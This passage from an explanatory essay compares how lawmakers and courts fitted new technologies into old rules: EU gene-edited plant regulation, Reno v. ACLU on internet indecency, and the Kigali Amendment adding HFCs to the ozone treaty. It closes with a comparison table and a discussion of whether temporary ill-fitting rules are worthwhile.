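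Some governments thought the new law went too far. In a statement published by the Council of the EU, Croatia objected that the law didn't ensure labeling and traceability for all the plants, and that countries couldn't ban their cultivation. Croatia also wanted measures against the contamination of other crops and a way to compensate farmers, especially organic ones. These objections don't depend on whether the plants are dangerous. A shopper may want to avoid gene-edited food for other reasons, which is harder if the plants don't have to be labeled.

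The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but according to the European Commission it won't apply until July 17, 2028, almost exactly ten years after the Court's ruling. Until then, the old GMO rules cover these plants. The Commission still has to decide what information breeders must provide to show that a plant belongs in category 1.

### The internet and broadcasting

In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the internet was enough like broadcasting for the government to restrict it similarly. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 had made it a crime to send "indecent" material online to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued, and a lower court blocked these provisions before the government could enforce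 them.

The First Amendment normally protects indecent speech between adults, but the Supreme Court had allowed more regulation of radio and television than of newspapers. In 1978, in *FCC v. Pacifica*, it had let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reprimand a radio station for broadcasting a comedian's monologue about swear words. The monologue had aired in the afternoon, when children might be listening. The government argued that this precedent supported the new law.

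Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven of the nine justices, first identified why the Court had treated broadcasting differently. Three features had mattered in earlier cases:

- Frequencies were scarce. Only a limited number of stations could broadcast without interfering with one another, so the government had to choose who got a license.
- Broadcasts were invasive. A listener who turned on the radio could hear something offensive before any warning.
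- The government had regulated broadcasting extensively for a long time.

The Court found none of these features online. Anyone with a phone line could publish, and the government estimated that 40 million people were using the internet. The lower court had found that users seldom came across sexual material by accident, because they had to take several steps to reach it and usually saw a warning first. Governments had never supervised the internet the way they had supervised broadcasting. The Court therefore gave online speech full First Amendment protection and struck down the restrictions on indecent material.

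A history of regulation is the weakest of the three reasons, because no new medium can have one. If judges relied on it alone, they would have to reject every comparison between a new medium and an old one, however similar the two were. Scarcity and invasiveness concern how a medium works, and people can check whether a new medium has them.

*Pacifica* also involved a much milder rule than the 1996 law. The FCC had objected to the time of the monologue's broadcast, but it hadn't banned the monologue or sent anyone to prison. Under the 1996 law, the Court said, a parent who emailed information about birth control to their 17-year-old at college could go to prison if people in the college town considered the message offensive. So even if the internet had been exactly like radio, *Pacifica* would have been weak support for such a law.

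In a separate opinion joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor instead compared the law to zoning, which lets a city keep children out of certain businesses. A child who tries to enter a strip club can't easily hide his age from the person at the door. In 1997 most websites had no cheap, reliable way to check a visitor's age. To be sure of obeying the law, a publisher would often have had to keep adults out too.

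The internet lacked the age checks that O'Connor's comparison depended on. Her reasoning suggests that a law that kept out only children might be acceptable if websites became able to check ages. In 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that their visitors are adults. The Court didn't overrule *Reno*, partly because the 1996 law had effectively banned speech that adults were entitled to. But Justice Clarence Thomas also described in his opinion how much the internet had changed since the 1990s, now that many teenagers can watch videos on their phones almost anywhere.

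A finding that a new technology lacks some feature can therefore go out of date. The judges in 1997 relied on how people used the internet then, but later users saw videos they hadn't searched for. This doesn't make the original decision wrong, but a lawyer who cites it today has to show that its facts still hold.

### Refrigerants under the ozone treaty

Governments can also extend an existing rule to something outside its original category. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The central examples are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. As companies gave up CFCs, many switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do almost no damage to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a ton of HFC-134a,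 a common refrigerant, warms the planet about as much as 1,430 tons of carbon dioxide.

The countries in the treaty agreed to add HFCs to it on October 15, 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda. Richer countries promised to cut their use by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045. India and some others have until 2047 to cut theirs by 85 percent. The amendment took effect in 2019, and more than 160 countries have ratified it.

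HFCs lacked the feature that had justified the treaty, but they shared what its rules act on. The treaty limits each country's consumption, which it calculates as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

A government can measure these quantities if few factories make the chemical and importers need licenses. Many of the companies that had made CFCs also made HFCs and sold them to the same kinds of customers, such as makers of refrigerators and air conditioners. Customs officers already knew how to check shipments of refrigerants. The treaty also had a fund that helped developing countries pay for new equipment, and experts who knew which substitutes worked.

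The negotiators did have to change the unit of measurement. The original treaty multiplied the amount of each chemical by its power to destroy ozone. HFC-134a has no power to destroy ozone, so a country using 100 tons would have had a total of zero. The Kigali Amendment multiplies by warming power instead, which makes the total 100 × 1,430, or the equivalent of 143,000 tons of carbon dioxide.

Island states and others proposed adding HFCs to the ozone treaty in 2009, but agreement took seven years. Several countries, including India and China, at first argued that HFCs belonged in the climate treaties because they were a climate problem. The choice of treaty had practical consequences, because the climate treaties of the time demanded less from developing countries. The longer deadlines for developing countries and money from the fund helped settle the dispute.

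The ozone treaty had helped create the HFC problem by driving companies away from CFCs, so supporters also argued that its members had some responsibility for the replacements. That was a good reason for the members to act, but it didn't show that their rules would work. The evidence for that came from the similarities between HFCs and CFCs in factories, customers and trade.

The rules also don't suit every HFC equally well. HFC-23, for example, is an unwanted by-product of making another refrigerant. A factory can release it into the air, so regulators can't tell from import licenses and sales records how much is produced. The amendment therefore requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable. In 2018, before this requirement took effect, atmospheric measurements showed record emissions of HFC-23, even though China and India had reported large cuts.

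Because the countries amended the treaty openly, nobody had to pretend that HFCs destroy ozone. Judges have less freedom, because they have to decide whether the existing wording applies and leave it to others to write new rules. The NTSB couldn't write separate rules for drones, and the Court of Justice couldn't create two categories of gene-edited plants.

### Comparing the five cases

| New technology | Existing category | Reason for the old rule | Did the new technology share it? | Outcome |
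|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cars | Locomotives | Damage to roads, frightened horses | Partly | Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896 |
| Drones | Aircraft | Danger from bad flying | Yes, but many related rules assumed a pilot on board | The FAA granted exemptions, then wrote a separate rule in 2016 |
| Gene-edited plants | GMOs | Foreign genes, or methods without a safety record | Often no foreign genes; a short safety record | The EU adopted separate rules that apply from 2028 |
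| Internet | Broadcasting | Scarce frequencies, unexpected content, past regulation | Not in 1997 | The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules |
| HFCs | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Damage to the ozone layer | No, but the points of control were largely the same | Countries extended the treaty in 2016 |

Whether a technology fit a rule's legal category was a poor guide to whether the rule would work. Cars, drones and gene-edited plants all met the legal definitions in existing rules, but lawmakers or regulators eventually wrote different rules for each. HFCs fell outside the ozone treaty's category, yet its controls suited most of them well. Asking whether the new technology has what the rule acts on, the second of the six questions to ask before borrowing a rule, would have been more useful in all five cases than asking what to call the technology.

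Each repair also relied on a quantity that inspectors could measure and that was related to the harm. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons, and the FAA wrote its rule for drones under 55 pounds. The EU counts and measures genetic changes, and the Kigali Amendment converts each gas into an amount of carbon dioxide. Such limits still need updating, and the three-ton limit was later raised to five.

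### Is a bad rule better than none?

People who extend an old rule often know that it doesn't fit, and defend the extension as temporary. If Geraghty's ruling had stood, the FAA would have had no enforceable rule against flying a drone at pedestrians until it wrote a new one. A victim could still have sued, and the police might have been able to charge the pilot with another offense. Treating drones as aircraft also let the agency approve safe flights one at a time and learn from them.

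This defense depends partly on how easily people can get an exemption. Astraeus applied in May 2014 and received permission in September. British motorists had no comparable procedure and had to wait for Parliament to change the law. European plant breeders could apply for a GMO authorization, but that was the process they considered unsuitable.

Whether a temporary rule is worth keeping also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a badly fitting rule prevents $50 million in accidents a year but also prevents $30 million in useful activity. If lawmakers need two years to write a better rule either way, keeping the old one until then saves a net $40 million. But suppose they would take two years without the old rule and ten years with it, because the matter would seem less urgent. Then keeping the old rule costs $300 million in lost activity, while having no rule costs $100 million in accidents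 over the two years before the better rule prevents them without the loss.

The numbers are invented, but delays of this length happen. Nobody knows how quickly the EU would have acted if the Court had exempted gene-edited plants. Critics might have pushed it to write rules sooner, or it might have written none. A burdensome temporary rule can still be worth keeping if a mistake would be irreversible, as it might be with a plant that spreads into the wild.

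In *Reno*, the defense fails for another reason. Websites couldn't reliably check ages in 1997, so the rule would have silenced many adults. It would also have missed foreign websites that American prosecutors couldn't reach. A temporary rule should at least prevent some of the harm without causing more of its own.

### Why the five cases give no base rate

Four of these cases were bad fits and one was a good fit, but that doesn't show that extending an old rule fails 80 percent of the time. The cases are useful illustrations because each left a clear record of a dispute over the category or the rule. Like the couriers caught at Kennedy Airport, they are not a random sample.

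Old rules that fit new technologies well attract less attention. When swindlers began to use email, American prosecutors could charge them under the 1952 wire fraud law. The law worked because the harm came from the lie and the loss of money, which were the same in an email as in a phone call. Hardly anyone remembers this as a case of regulating a new technology, so it seldom appears on lists of precedents.

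The historical record also omits some cases where existing rules fit a new technology badly. If an inventor gave up on a steam carriage in 1870 because nobody would buy one that legally had to follow a man on foot, historians have no court judgment to read.

To find a base rate, a researcher would have to choose a country and a period and list every invention that came under an existing rule. The researcher would also have to decide whether to count drones as one case or count each aviation rule separately, since the rule against recklessness fit drones and the rule about the cockpit entrance didn't.
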